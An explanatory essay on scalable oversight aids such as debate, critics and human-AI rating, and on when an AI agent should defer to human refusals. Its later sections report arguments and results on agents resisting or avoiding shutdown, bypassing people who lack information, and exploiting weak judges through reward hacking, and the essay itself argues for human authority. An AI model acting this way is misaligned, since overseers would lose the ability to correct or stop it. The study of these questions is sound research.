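In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI model break each question into about nine parts, answer them and state its confidence in each answer. People answered the parts where its confidence was low, and the model combined everything into a final answer. On questions that were hard for the model, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points for long reading passages, 18 for very difficult exam questions and 10 for facts that needed a web search. It made no difference to detecting deception, and it lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by about 42 points. Each figure is based on roughly 30 questions or fewer.

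The deception tasks failed because the model's sub-questions did not address the original question. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A designer should check that correct answers to the sub-questions would settle the original question.

Even a good division lets errors add up. Suppose the orange-sky plan is acceptable only if ten factual claims about it are true, and people judge each claim correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they judge all ten correctly is

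0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To get all ten right 95 per cent of the time, they would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable on each.

Most of the resulting mistakes are wrong refusals. If all ten claims are true, people will reject the plan 40 per cent of the time, because one misjudged claim is enough. If exactly one claim is false, they will approve the plan only about 3 per cent of the time, because they would have to misjudge that claim and get the other nine right. Division therefore suits an agent that would otherwise do nothing, but an agent with good grounds for confidence, like Rob with his hotel rooms, can lose a lot by using it.

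The parts can also share a mistake, just as people can. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. Ten papers might all conclude that a new model is safe while relying on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the ten papers together are little more reliable than one.

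Bowkis and colleagues add that some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment is to the danger in question. Division helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they think how often this is true in their field is an open question.

### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic lists flaws in a piece of work, so a reviewer can check them without having to find them. In early experiments, OpenAI found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work. But models could also recognise flawed answers without managing to explain the flaw, so a short list of flaws is weak evidence that there are no others.

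Pointing people to the right passage seems to work well when the documents contain the answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether court cases meet the requirements for a judgment when the defendant has not responded. The assistant cited the documents it relied on. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 points, from roughly 88 to 94 per cent, and they worked about a quarter to a third faster.

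Critics have more trouble when a flaw depends on what the work is for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One AI reviewer caught a physiologically impossible heart rate. Another criticized a method's accuracy, but an expert objected that the method may have been meant to come close to the best accuracy with less computation. A critic could similarly find an error in the chemistry of the orange-sky plan. It could also list the loss of the blue sky as a flaw, but Alice would still have to decide how serious that is.

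### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so that a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still tell which answer is right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar scientific topics, such as organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Guessing would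 be right 50 per cent of the time.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar science, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved people's judgement in both studies, but the single adviser did not. Among people who started with the right answer about COVID-19 and met an adviser arguing for the wrong one, only 49 per cent still had the right answer at the end. In the second study, the debate corrected some false beliefs but did not make people reliable. The 57.6 per cent comes from only about 90 people, who were wrong more often than chance at the start, and it is not clearly better than chance.

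Judges' confidence helped somewhat to show which answers to trust. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of the judgements were made with that much confidence. An agent could act on those answers and look for other help with the rest.

A real adviser would presumably be right more than half the time, which makes it harder to beat. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question an AI model about law, medicine and an invented language. The model, now very old, was right on 75 per cent of the questions. People were right on about 56 per cent before talking to it and 71 per cent afterwards, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Reading arguments for both sides first did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong.

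Debate can also fail if a dishonest debater divides its case into many parts, only one of which is false, and neither debater can work out which. The honest debater then cannot show the judge the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that one debater divide the question into parts and the other give a probability for each. The debater who divides the question earns a reward only by correctly predicting whether a probability is too high or too low, so it should gain little from hiding a mistake that it cannot locate itself. The procedure still ends by comparing probabilities with human judgement, so it needs parts that people can judge.

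More capable AI may make all of this harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes tests of several oversight methods. Debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a model trained without a critic quickly learned to exploit a weaker judge's mistakes, while a model trained through debate did not. The judge in that study was another AI and the subject was mathematics, so the result is only indirect evidence about human judges and no evidence about values.

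### Combining human and AI ratings

People and AI systems often make different mistakes, so a combination could be more accurate than either. Researchers call this human-AI complementarity. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested it on 1,918 AI-written sentences that might be false. Individual people were right about 75.1 per cent of the time, a majority vote 80.6 per cent, and an AI fact-checker 87.7 per cent.

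The fact-checker judged each sentence many times, and the researchers used its agreement with itself as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, and the majority of people were right 71.3 per cent of the time. Handing those sentences to people therefore gained

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 - 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

and brought the total to 89.3 per cent.

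Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong. Search results and quotations without a verdict worked best, raising accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. This brought the combined accuracy to 91.3 per cent. A short debate between two AI-written cases did not help. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped either, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

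Tests on more varied tasks have been less encouraging. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points by combining people with an AI that was 19 points more accurate than the people were. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions on which people and AI were more evenly matched. Groups of three people got 62.5 per cent right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have got 78.0 per cent. The researchers tried 260 set-ups for choosing between human and AI answers, and on average these did slightly worse than the better source alone.

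People's mistakes were more like the AI's when they had its help. When they saw three possible answers from Claude, each with a reason, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent. But on the questions that Claude got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent without the answers. They also recognised 81.2 per cent of the unsafe detailed plans, compared with 89.7 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the differences. Still, a designer should count how often people catch the AI's mistakes, because they can catch fewer of the errors it misses while their overall accuracy stays the same.

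One remedy is for an AI to set out evidence for and against each answer without recommending any. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this on people who had to identify which law a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, this method did less damage than a recommendation with an explanation. When the AI was right, people were correct 82.0 per cent of the time with this method and 86.7 per cent with the recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance.

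Jain and colleagues expect human ratings to remain necessary partly because people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. This claim is too strong if it refers to the preferences people state, since their answers can depart from what they value. The method of combining ratings also needs questions with known answers to determine when to trust the AI's confidence and when to trust people's. Shi and colleagues excluded any question set whose answer key they could not rely on, and pure value questions have no answer key.

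### Small trials before a large decision

A trial lets people observe an outcome instead of guessing at it. Rob can book Alice one night in an unfamiliar hotel before he books her a month there. Before anyone changed the sky, volunteers could live for a few months in a town with orange-tinted light, while researchers measured their sleep and mood and grew crops under the same light.

Small trials miss rare harms. If the light made one person in a thousand seriously ill, a trial with 100 people would miss this about 90 per cent of the time. A trial would need about 3,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of including even one case, and researchers might still attribute that case to something else. Trials also miss effects that appear only at full scale or after many years. And the volunteers would know that they would see a blue sky again, as people do during a polar winter.

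Bowkis and colleagues point out that most sciences correct their mistakes by trying things and seeing what fails, which requires failures to be safe. An AI system wrongly judged safe might do catastrophic damage before anyone noticed the error. The orange-sky plan has the same problem if the only convincing trial is a permanent change to the atmosphere. A designer can at least require that each trial be reversible and decide beforehand which results would stop the plan.

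### Deliberation among citizens

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give ordinary people time and help to think about a public question. Organisers usually choose people at random, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts and have them discuss the question in small moderated groups. Participants in a deliberative poll answer the same questions in private before and after the discussions.

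In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. The participants' views on policy changed considerably and became less polarised than those of a comparison group who stayed at home. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country replace its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed the following year. These cases show that deliberation changes people's views and a small group can reach a conclusion the public accepts. Neither shows that the later views were more accurate, because nobody had a correct answer to compare them with.

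Discussion itself did not improve accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Carro and colleagues had groups of two to four people read a debate and then discuss it for up to ten minutes. Participants were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. The best result in the study, 65.3 per cent, came from taking a vote without discussion and giving more weight to confident people. Assemblies get far more than ten minutes, so this may be weak evidence about a well-run weekend assembly.

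Their experiments with AI judges suggest why a group's make-up matters. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (16.5 against 8.6 per cent). In panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, the pattern reversed (11.1 against 27.8 per cent). People may behave differently, but it seems sensible to choose a varied group and let members vote privately instead of requiring them to agree.

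A designer can put a value question to several assemblies that do not communicate and that have different moderators and briefings. If the assemblies reach similar conclusions, the result probably does not depend on who spoke first. They could still share a mistake that is common in their society.

### What people would say after ideal reflection

A more ambitious idea is to predict what people would say if they had as much time, knowledge and reflection as they wanted. Rob would treat Alice's actual answer as evidence about the answer this idealised Alice would give.

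One objection is that a person thinking in ideal conditions may be too far from the real situation to judge it. The journalist Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique, then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. He must already have known it was very unpleasant, but experiencing it taught him something that descriptions had not.

Christiano's defence is that the idealised person chooses which experiences to have. If she thinks an experience would improve her views, she can have it, whatever the cost or technology required. An idealised Alice could live under an orange sky for forty years before giving her answer. This defence deals with cases like Hitchens's if she chooses well, but she might decline an experience because it is horrible, even though people who will have to live through it depend on her judgement.

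Reflection can also lead people astray. One critic regards gut reactions as the real safety check. On this view, someone may reason her way to believing that a class of people must die to bring about a golden age, and only her feeling that killing so many people is wrong will stop her. Dai replied that people cannot trust such feelings in unfamiliar circumstances. If both are right, people cannot safely rely on either reflection or instinct to judge futures very different from the present.

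The conclusions a person reaches through reflection may depend on where she starts. If the idealised Alice spends her first year with farmers who have lost their harvests to drought, she will probably choose a different second year than if she had started among landscape painters. Even if she does what she then thinks best at every step, the two paths may never converge. Christiano's defence gives her control over her path, but it does not guarantee that every path leads to the same conclusions, or establish which one Rob should follow.

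Christiano accepts that the process could also break the person who reflects in some ways, and mentions two worries raised by others. Vladimir Slepnev suggests that the idealised person might conclude that she is probably living in a simulation, and change her behaviour as a result. Dai suggests that she might look after her idealised self instead of the real person she is meant to speak for. Ordinary mistakes could accumulate too. If each of 50 steps had a 2 per cent chance of introducing an error that later steps built on, she would have only a 36 per cent chance of avoiding all such errors.

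Rob also has no way to check his prediction, because he will never meet the idealised Alice. Imagining her seems more useful as a guide to what help to offer. He can ask the real Alice what she would want to learn and whom she would want to hear from before she decides. She may answer that much more reliably than the question about the sky, and he can then arrange some of what she asks for.

### The orange-sky plan in parts

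Combining these aids, a designer could divide the decision about the orange sky roughly as follows.

| Part of the question | Help available | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Would the plan stop the warming? | Critics, debate and independent calculations | Errors that all the calculations share |
| What would it do to harvests? | The same, plus small trials | Effects that appear only at full scale |
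| Is there a gentler plan? | Critics that search for alternatives | Plans that nobody has thought of |
| How would people feel after forty years? | Trials with tinted light, reports from people in similar places | The effect of knowing that the change is permanent |
| How should their feelings count against those of people alive now? | Deliberation and reflection | Possibly the whole question |
| Does a blue sky matter apart from anyone's feelings? | Deliberation and reflection | Possibly the whole question |

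The first four parts are factual, though the fourth is very hard, and help with them may be enough to settle the decision. If the plan would not stop the warming, nobody has to work out what a blue sky is worth. Suppose instead that it would prevent harm worth 100 on some scale and do 30 of damage to harvests and other things. It is then worth carrying out if losing the blue sky costs less than 70. (Even the 100 depends on value judgements, since somebody has to weigh flooded cities against failed crops.)

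If people who have heard the evidence and thought about it put the loss between 5 and 40, they agree about the plan even though they value the sky differently. If their figures run from 20 to 500, they have learned from the help exactly what they disagree about, but they still disagree. Making people 99.5 per cent reliable on every factual part of the question would not narrow that range.

Help may still change people's answers to the last two parts. A critic could point out to Alice that her view of the sky conflicts with what she has said about damming rivers, and a debate could give her an argument she hadn't considered. She might welcome both. But the experiments identified useful help by counting correct answers, and Rob has no correct answers to count here, so he cannot tell from her new answer whether he has helped her or merely influenced her.

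Rob can compare the results of different kinds of help. Suppose one group of people hears a debate, another spends a month under orange light, and a third meets as an assembly. If the three groups disagreed widely at first and end up with similar views, Rob has some reason to rely on the view they share. If they understand the plan equally well and are still as divided as before, another debate is unlikely to make them agree.

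## Deciding who decides when an answer carries no information

Suppose Alice has heard the debates and spent a month under orange light, and she says no when Rob asks her about the sky. Rob concludes that her answer is still no evidence of what is good for her. He then has to decide whether her refusal should stop him.

Her refusal might stop him for either of two reasons. It may be evidence that the plan is bad, or the decision may be hers to make whether or not she makes it well. Doctors generally accept a patient's refusal of an operation even when they are sure the patient is wrong, so they are not treating the refusal as evidence about the operation.

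The value of information supplies only the first reason. If Alice's answer carries no information, she is as likely to approve a bad plan as a good one, so obeying her is no better than flipping a coin. Rob expects to do at least as well by carrying out the plan if it looks good to him and dropping it if it looks bad. An agent that cares only about outcomes therefore has no reason of its own to let such an answer decide what it does.

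### Fully updated deference

An agent can also lose its reason to defer by learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection to assistance games, and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and prints an exchange about it between him and Russell. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.)

Suppose Rob thinks Alice has one of three utility functions, each equally likely. The best plan under each is worth 100 if that function is hers and 0 otherwise. Rob starts on one of these plans, and Alice reaches for the off switch.

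1. Her reaction rules out his first guess. If he switches to one of the other two plans, he has an even chance of being right, so this is worth 50.
2. If he lets her switch him off, she will pursue her aims herself. She is less capable than Rob but knows what she wants, so this is worth, say, 60. Of these two options, he should let her.
3. He could also refuse, question and watch her until he knows which function is hers, and then act. If this is worth 95 after the cost of the delay, it beats both.
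4. Rob can foresee all this, so he has a reason to resist the switch now, while he is still unsure.

If one of the three functions is Alice's, she gains from Rob's resistance. But if none of them is, Rob will settle on whichever fits her behaviour least badly, and her protests will only help him choose among the three. The 2022 article describes an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once it has asked people for their favourite colour, it has no further use for them.

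Deferring to Alice is worthwhile for Rob only if her behaviour reflects what she values, and in that case he can learn from it. A designer might try to keep him unsure of her utility function by making him believe that nothing she does could reveal it, but he would then have no reason to expect that Alice, after switching him off, would do better than he would.

Hard value questions can cause this problem long before a machine has learned nearly everything, although people usually discuss it as a problem for very capable future machines. If Rob regards people's answers about the sky as noise, he already expects to learn nothing more from them, however little he knows.

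Russell replied that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops looking for evidence before it is certain, once further evidence is no longer worth gathering. It then maximises the average of the remaining possible goals, and he expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can now write.

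Ivan Vendrov has argued that if the prior includes people's true values and the agent updates correctly, it will resist being switched off only when switching it off would be worse for them. On this view, learning is not the problem, because an agent that has truly learned our values does not need to defer. Christiano agreed that the difficulty lies in specifying how the agent learns, but explained why the objection still matters. Many researchers want an agent that accepts correction because they do not expect to get the prior or the error model right, and they would still need to get both right if they made the agent uncertain.

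Both seem correct, and together they imply that the danger depends on the question. Christiano reports that Russell hopes research on human thinking can improve models of people fast enough to keep up with AI. That is plausible for hotels, where Alice's later satisfaction can correct Rob's model. It is much less plausible for the sky, because Rob cannot separate her values from her errors by asking, and nobody's experience can show him which assumptions were wrong.

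### What a learner gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what is lost when a robot always obeys. In the paper's model, a person orders a robot to take some action in each of many rounds. She knows her preferences but makes mistakes. An obedient robot follows each order, while a learning robot infers her preferences from all her orders so far and takes whichever action seems best given those preferences.

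"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot that learns ideally from a person's orders never does worse on average, in any round, than a robot that always obeys. The ideal learner always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. In the long run, it follows orders only when they are right. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

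Milli and colleagues then simulated robots that, unlike the ideal learner, had the wrong model of the person. When the model left out features she cared about, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than if it had always followed orders. When the model included features that did not matter to her, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right model, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

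Suppose Rob's model of Alice's preferences covers the price and location of hotels but not noise. If she tells him to book a more expensive hotel further from the centre because it is quiet, he can only interpret her order as a mistake. If his model also covered noise, breakfast and the colour of the curtains, he could explain her order in several ways and would be more likely to follow it.

An answer can seem to carry no information because the agent's model omits what the answer is about. If Rob's model of the climate plan covers temperatures and harvests but not the colour of the sky, no values he can imagine would explain Alice's refusal, so he will put it down to error. Before letting an agent dismiss answers as noise, a designer should check whether people keep mentioning something the model leaves out.

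Milli and colleagues also propose an automatic check. The robot obeys its first ten orders and tests whether its model can explain each one separately. If it often cannot, the robot assumes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than a learner without the check when the model lacked features, and just as well when it lacked none. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

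### When the agent itself is faulty

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such a check helps only if the part of the agent that runs it works. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for the assistance game.) For example, an agent might record two different actions as the same one. It could then pass the check by perfectly predicting a person who always chooses the better action, and afterward always perform the worse one.

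His main example is a sign error. An agent can choose a modest plan worth 1 or an ambitious plan, which is worth 2 in half of all cases and -50 in the other half. The person knows which case she is in. One agent in ten has a minus sign where a plus should be, or the reverse, and so values the ambitious plan at 54 when it is really worth -50. Whatever she tells it, a faulty agent picks the ambitious plan. Even with perfect instructions, the average over all the agents is

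0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 - 0.05 × 50 = -1.05

An off switch does not help if the agent decides whether to respect it, because the faulty agent is sure the person is wrong. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the switch, she can order the modest plan every time and switch off any agent that starts on the ambitious one. This policy has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The faulty agent estimates that the rule throws away a plan worth 54. The designer cannot tell in advance which agents are faulty, and so has good reason to impose the rule anyway. A designer should not rely on an agent's calculation that deferring is worthless, because that calculation may contain the error the switch is meant to catch.

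An agent hard-coded to obey shutdown orders may still avoid situations in which someone could give it one. The designer could reward it for being shut down, but if the reward is large, sound agents will shut down too and do nothing useful. A reward that exactly offsets what the agent loses by being shut down works only if avoiding the switch leaves the agent worse off. If the agent could gain even slightly by avoiding the switch, perhaps by using the switch's parts for another job, it would do so. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if everything else in the agent is wrong. He leaves open how to build an agent with no incentive to remove the module.

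### When the agent knows something the person does not

An agent may bypass a person even if its model is right and she reasons perfectly. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues give each side information the other lacks. In their example, Rob has written a program to delete some of Alice's files. Only he knows whether the program suits old or new operating systems, and only she knows which kind she has. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

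| | Program for old systems | Program for new systems |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has an old system | 3 | -5 |
| Alice has a new system | -1 | 5 |

If Rob always asks, Alice does best to approve only when she has a new system, and the average result is 1. Rob can do better by running the old-system program without asking and asking only about the new-system program. Running the old-system program is worth 1 on average. Asking about the new-system program is worth 2.5, because Alice approves it if her system is new. The average rises to 1.75, so Alice is better off when Rob bypasses her in half of all cases, even though she is perfectly rational.

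If Rob could tell Alice which program he had written, she would approve exactly the two good combinations. Deferring would then be worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and he would have no reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Giving people only some of the missing information can make the agent defer less often. In a version with three operating systems, Rob asks Alice less often when she can see the full version number instead of just its first digit, although the average result improves.

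So an agent that expects to do better by not asking should first try telling the person what it knows. Rob can do this in one sentence for a program, but he probably cannot explain the atmospheric chemistry behind the orange sky in a form that Alice could use.

### What an agent can do with an empty answer

If explaining more does not help, the agent has five main options.

| Option | Case for it | Cost | How it can fail |
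|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the prior | It is best by the agent's own estimate | People's answers have no effect | The prior leaves out what they objected to |
| Obey anyway | It limits the harm from a faulty agent | People may block good plans at random | They approve a disastrous plan |
| Take a safe default | It avoids new and irreversible harm | People lose whatever the plan would have gained | Doing nothing is not safe either |
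| Delay and keep options open | Somebody may learn something | Harm continues in the meantime | The question never gets any easier |
| Ask someone else | Others may know more | It takes time, and the first person has less say | They share the same error, or the agent picks them for their views |

Acting on the prior is often fine when the action is easy to undo. If Alice has no view about two similar hotels, Rob can book the one he thinks she would like, tell her so, and make sure she can cancel.

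In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that for less familiar or riskier decisions, an agent should notice when it doesn't know enough to decide well, ask for help, and do something safe until help arrives. His example is a coffee-making robot that has only worked on an empty counter and now finds a vase there. It cannot tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral.

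A model can be more cautious without becoming much less helpful. Plaut and his colleagues tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved software tools. They told the models to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. On scales from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. Plaut notes that the test did not show whether the change came from the option to quit or just from the reminder to be careful.

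Recognising when to be cautious may be the harder part. In one video game, an agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right learned to run to the right rather than to collect the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. They tried several methods for deciding when the agent should hand over to an expert, and some sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than handing over at random.

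Plaut also describes a proof that an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less, even where some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations. It also measures success against the mentor, so if the mentor's answers about the sky are no better than coin tosses, the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as chance. In a related result for agents with no mentor, the agent always has a safe fallback and explores only situations fairly close to familiar ones. This works if results get worse gradually as situations become stranger. But nobody can make a permanent change to the sky in small steps and stop at the first bad sign, and leaving the sky alone is not a safe fallback if the warming continues.

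Delay pays only if someone is likely enough to learn something. Suppose Rob thinks the plan has a 60 per cent chance of being good, and that it would gain 100 if good and lose 100 if bad. Acting now is worth 20. Waiting a year costs 10 in extra warming and has a probability r of revealing which it is. Waiting is therefore worth

r × 60 + (1 - r) × 20 - 10 = 10 + 40r

and beats acting now only if r is above 25 per cent. If a bad plan would lose 140 instead, the threshold falls to about 18 per cent. These figures come from Rob's own model, which may be too confident that there is nothing left to discover, so a designer could reasonably set a minimum delay for anything permanent. The delay should have an end date and a list of what people will try to find out, because a plan to stop warming is worth less every year that nobody decides.

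Asking someone else is most useful when Alice's answer is uninformative for reasons particular to her, such as never having stayed in a hotel of that kind. It helps little when nobody has the missing experience. Rob should not choose the other person himself, for the same reason that the child in the career example should not choose which parent to ask.

### Deference as a fixed rule

A designer can make an agent obey whether or not it expects obeying to be useful. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five separate, ranked aims. Waiting for approval comes first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects. The task comes last, and the weights are set so that it can't override the other four.

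In a simplified version with only two of these aims, the task is worth at most 10 in either direction, while waiting for approval earns 100 and acting without it loses 100. By skipping approval, Rob would give up 200 to gain at most 20, so he will wait even if he is certain of his plan and thinks Alice's answer is noise. Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, he does not need to be uncertain in order to defer, so the problem of fully updated deference does not arise as long as the ranking stays in place.

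Nayebi proves that an agent that is obedient in this way can still do harm on average, and that a disobedient one can do good. He can guarantee that people are no worse off on average than if the agent had been switched off at once, but only under two further assumptions. Switching the agent off must itself be acceptable on average, and the person must switch it off whenever her information implies that its action would be worse than stopping.

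People who cannot judge a plan may not meet the second assumption. If a plan has an expected value of -50 and Alice approves half of such plans whatever their merits, an agent that proposes one and obeys her loses 25 on average. The rule makes Rob wait for Alice's decision but doesn't improve it, so it needs other safeguards, such as several independent approvals for anything permanent.

The rule also has to work when implemented. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation stays small if the agent has learned its aims accurately enough and plans well enough, but he does not offer a ready-made method for current language models. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one modified by an attacker, will ever break the rule, although checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

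An agent that waited for approval of everything would be tiresome, and people would soon approve its requests without reading them. It seems sensible to apply the strict rule to actions that are hard to undo or that affect many people, and to let Rob decide minor matters such as breakfast.

### Authority that does not depend on being right

The main practical argument for a fixed rule is that it protects against the agent's own errors, as in Carey's example. This is still an argument about outcomes, and it would no longer apply if designers could prove that the agent's values and beliefs were right. Two other arguments would still apply even then.

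One consideration is legitimacy. People who have to live under an orange sky can ask who decided on it, by what right, and how to remove those responsible if it goes badly. A fair public vote gives them an answer even if the voters chose poorly, but an agent's calculation that they would like the sky doesn't, even if it was correct. Legitimacy also limits Alice's authority, since she can consent to changes to her own hotel room but can't consent to a new sky color on everyone else's behalf.

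The other reason is the value of deciding for oneself. Someone who chooses a slightly worse career may still be better off than if a machine had assigned her the best one, because her life is more fully her own. This reason is weak for hotel rooms, which many people would happily leave to an assistant, but strong for marriage, religion and the kind of world people want to live in.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a way to test these claims. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and defends a revised version of his "service conception". Roughly, someone has authority over you on a matter if you would better do what you already have reason to do by following their directions than by following your own judgement, and if getting the matter right is more important than deciding for yourself.

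Rob is designed so that what he has reason to do is serve Alice's interests. If her answer carries no information, following it serves them no better, so on that question she has no authority over him in Raz's sense. A value-of-information analysis gives the same result. Raz's account can still support a general rule of obedience, because an agent that is bad at telling which answers are empty may do better by following all of them than by choosing which to ignore.

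Rob may well judge climate plans better than Alice does, so she might do better by following his directions. But he has no authority over people, however good his judgement, if it matters more that they choose their own sky than that they choose the best one. Alice does not need to be a reliable judge to be entitled to refuse his rule. And if Rob has no interests of his own, he loses nothing comparable when someone else decides.

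Raz acknowledges that many people find his account implausible and that it may seem too thin. Its two conditions do not settle which matters people should decide for themselves. Leaders of AI companies argued publicly about this question in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes executives at Anthropic's competitors defending human control, and reports that some Anthropic employees thought people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by rejecting any surrender of self-determination and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car.

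Amodei's distinction is useful, but some tasks also involve governing. For example, a system that stopped climate change by turning the sky orange would have completed a task, but it would also have made a decision for everyone.

An answer that carries no information can still have authority, but only if the people giving it know they are making a decision. If Alice half-attentively ticks "no" in a survey about sky colours, with no idea that anything depends on it, she has given Rob neither evidence nor a decision. He should tell people that the evidence does not settle the question, explain what will happen after each answer, and leave the choice to a procedure they accept as fair. Their choice may then bind him even if he can learn nothing from it about what is good for them.

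Most of the people who would live under the new sky have not been born, so they cannot take part in any procedure. People alive now would decide for them only because somebody has to, which is a reason to prefer options that later generations could still change. Keeping the sky blue leaves them the choice, since an orange sky would be permanent, although some of the damage from the warming would be permanent too.
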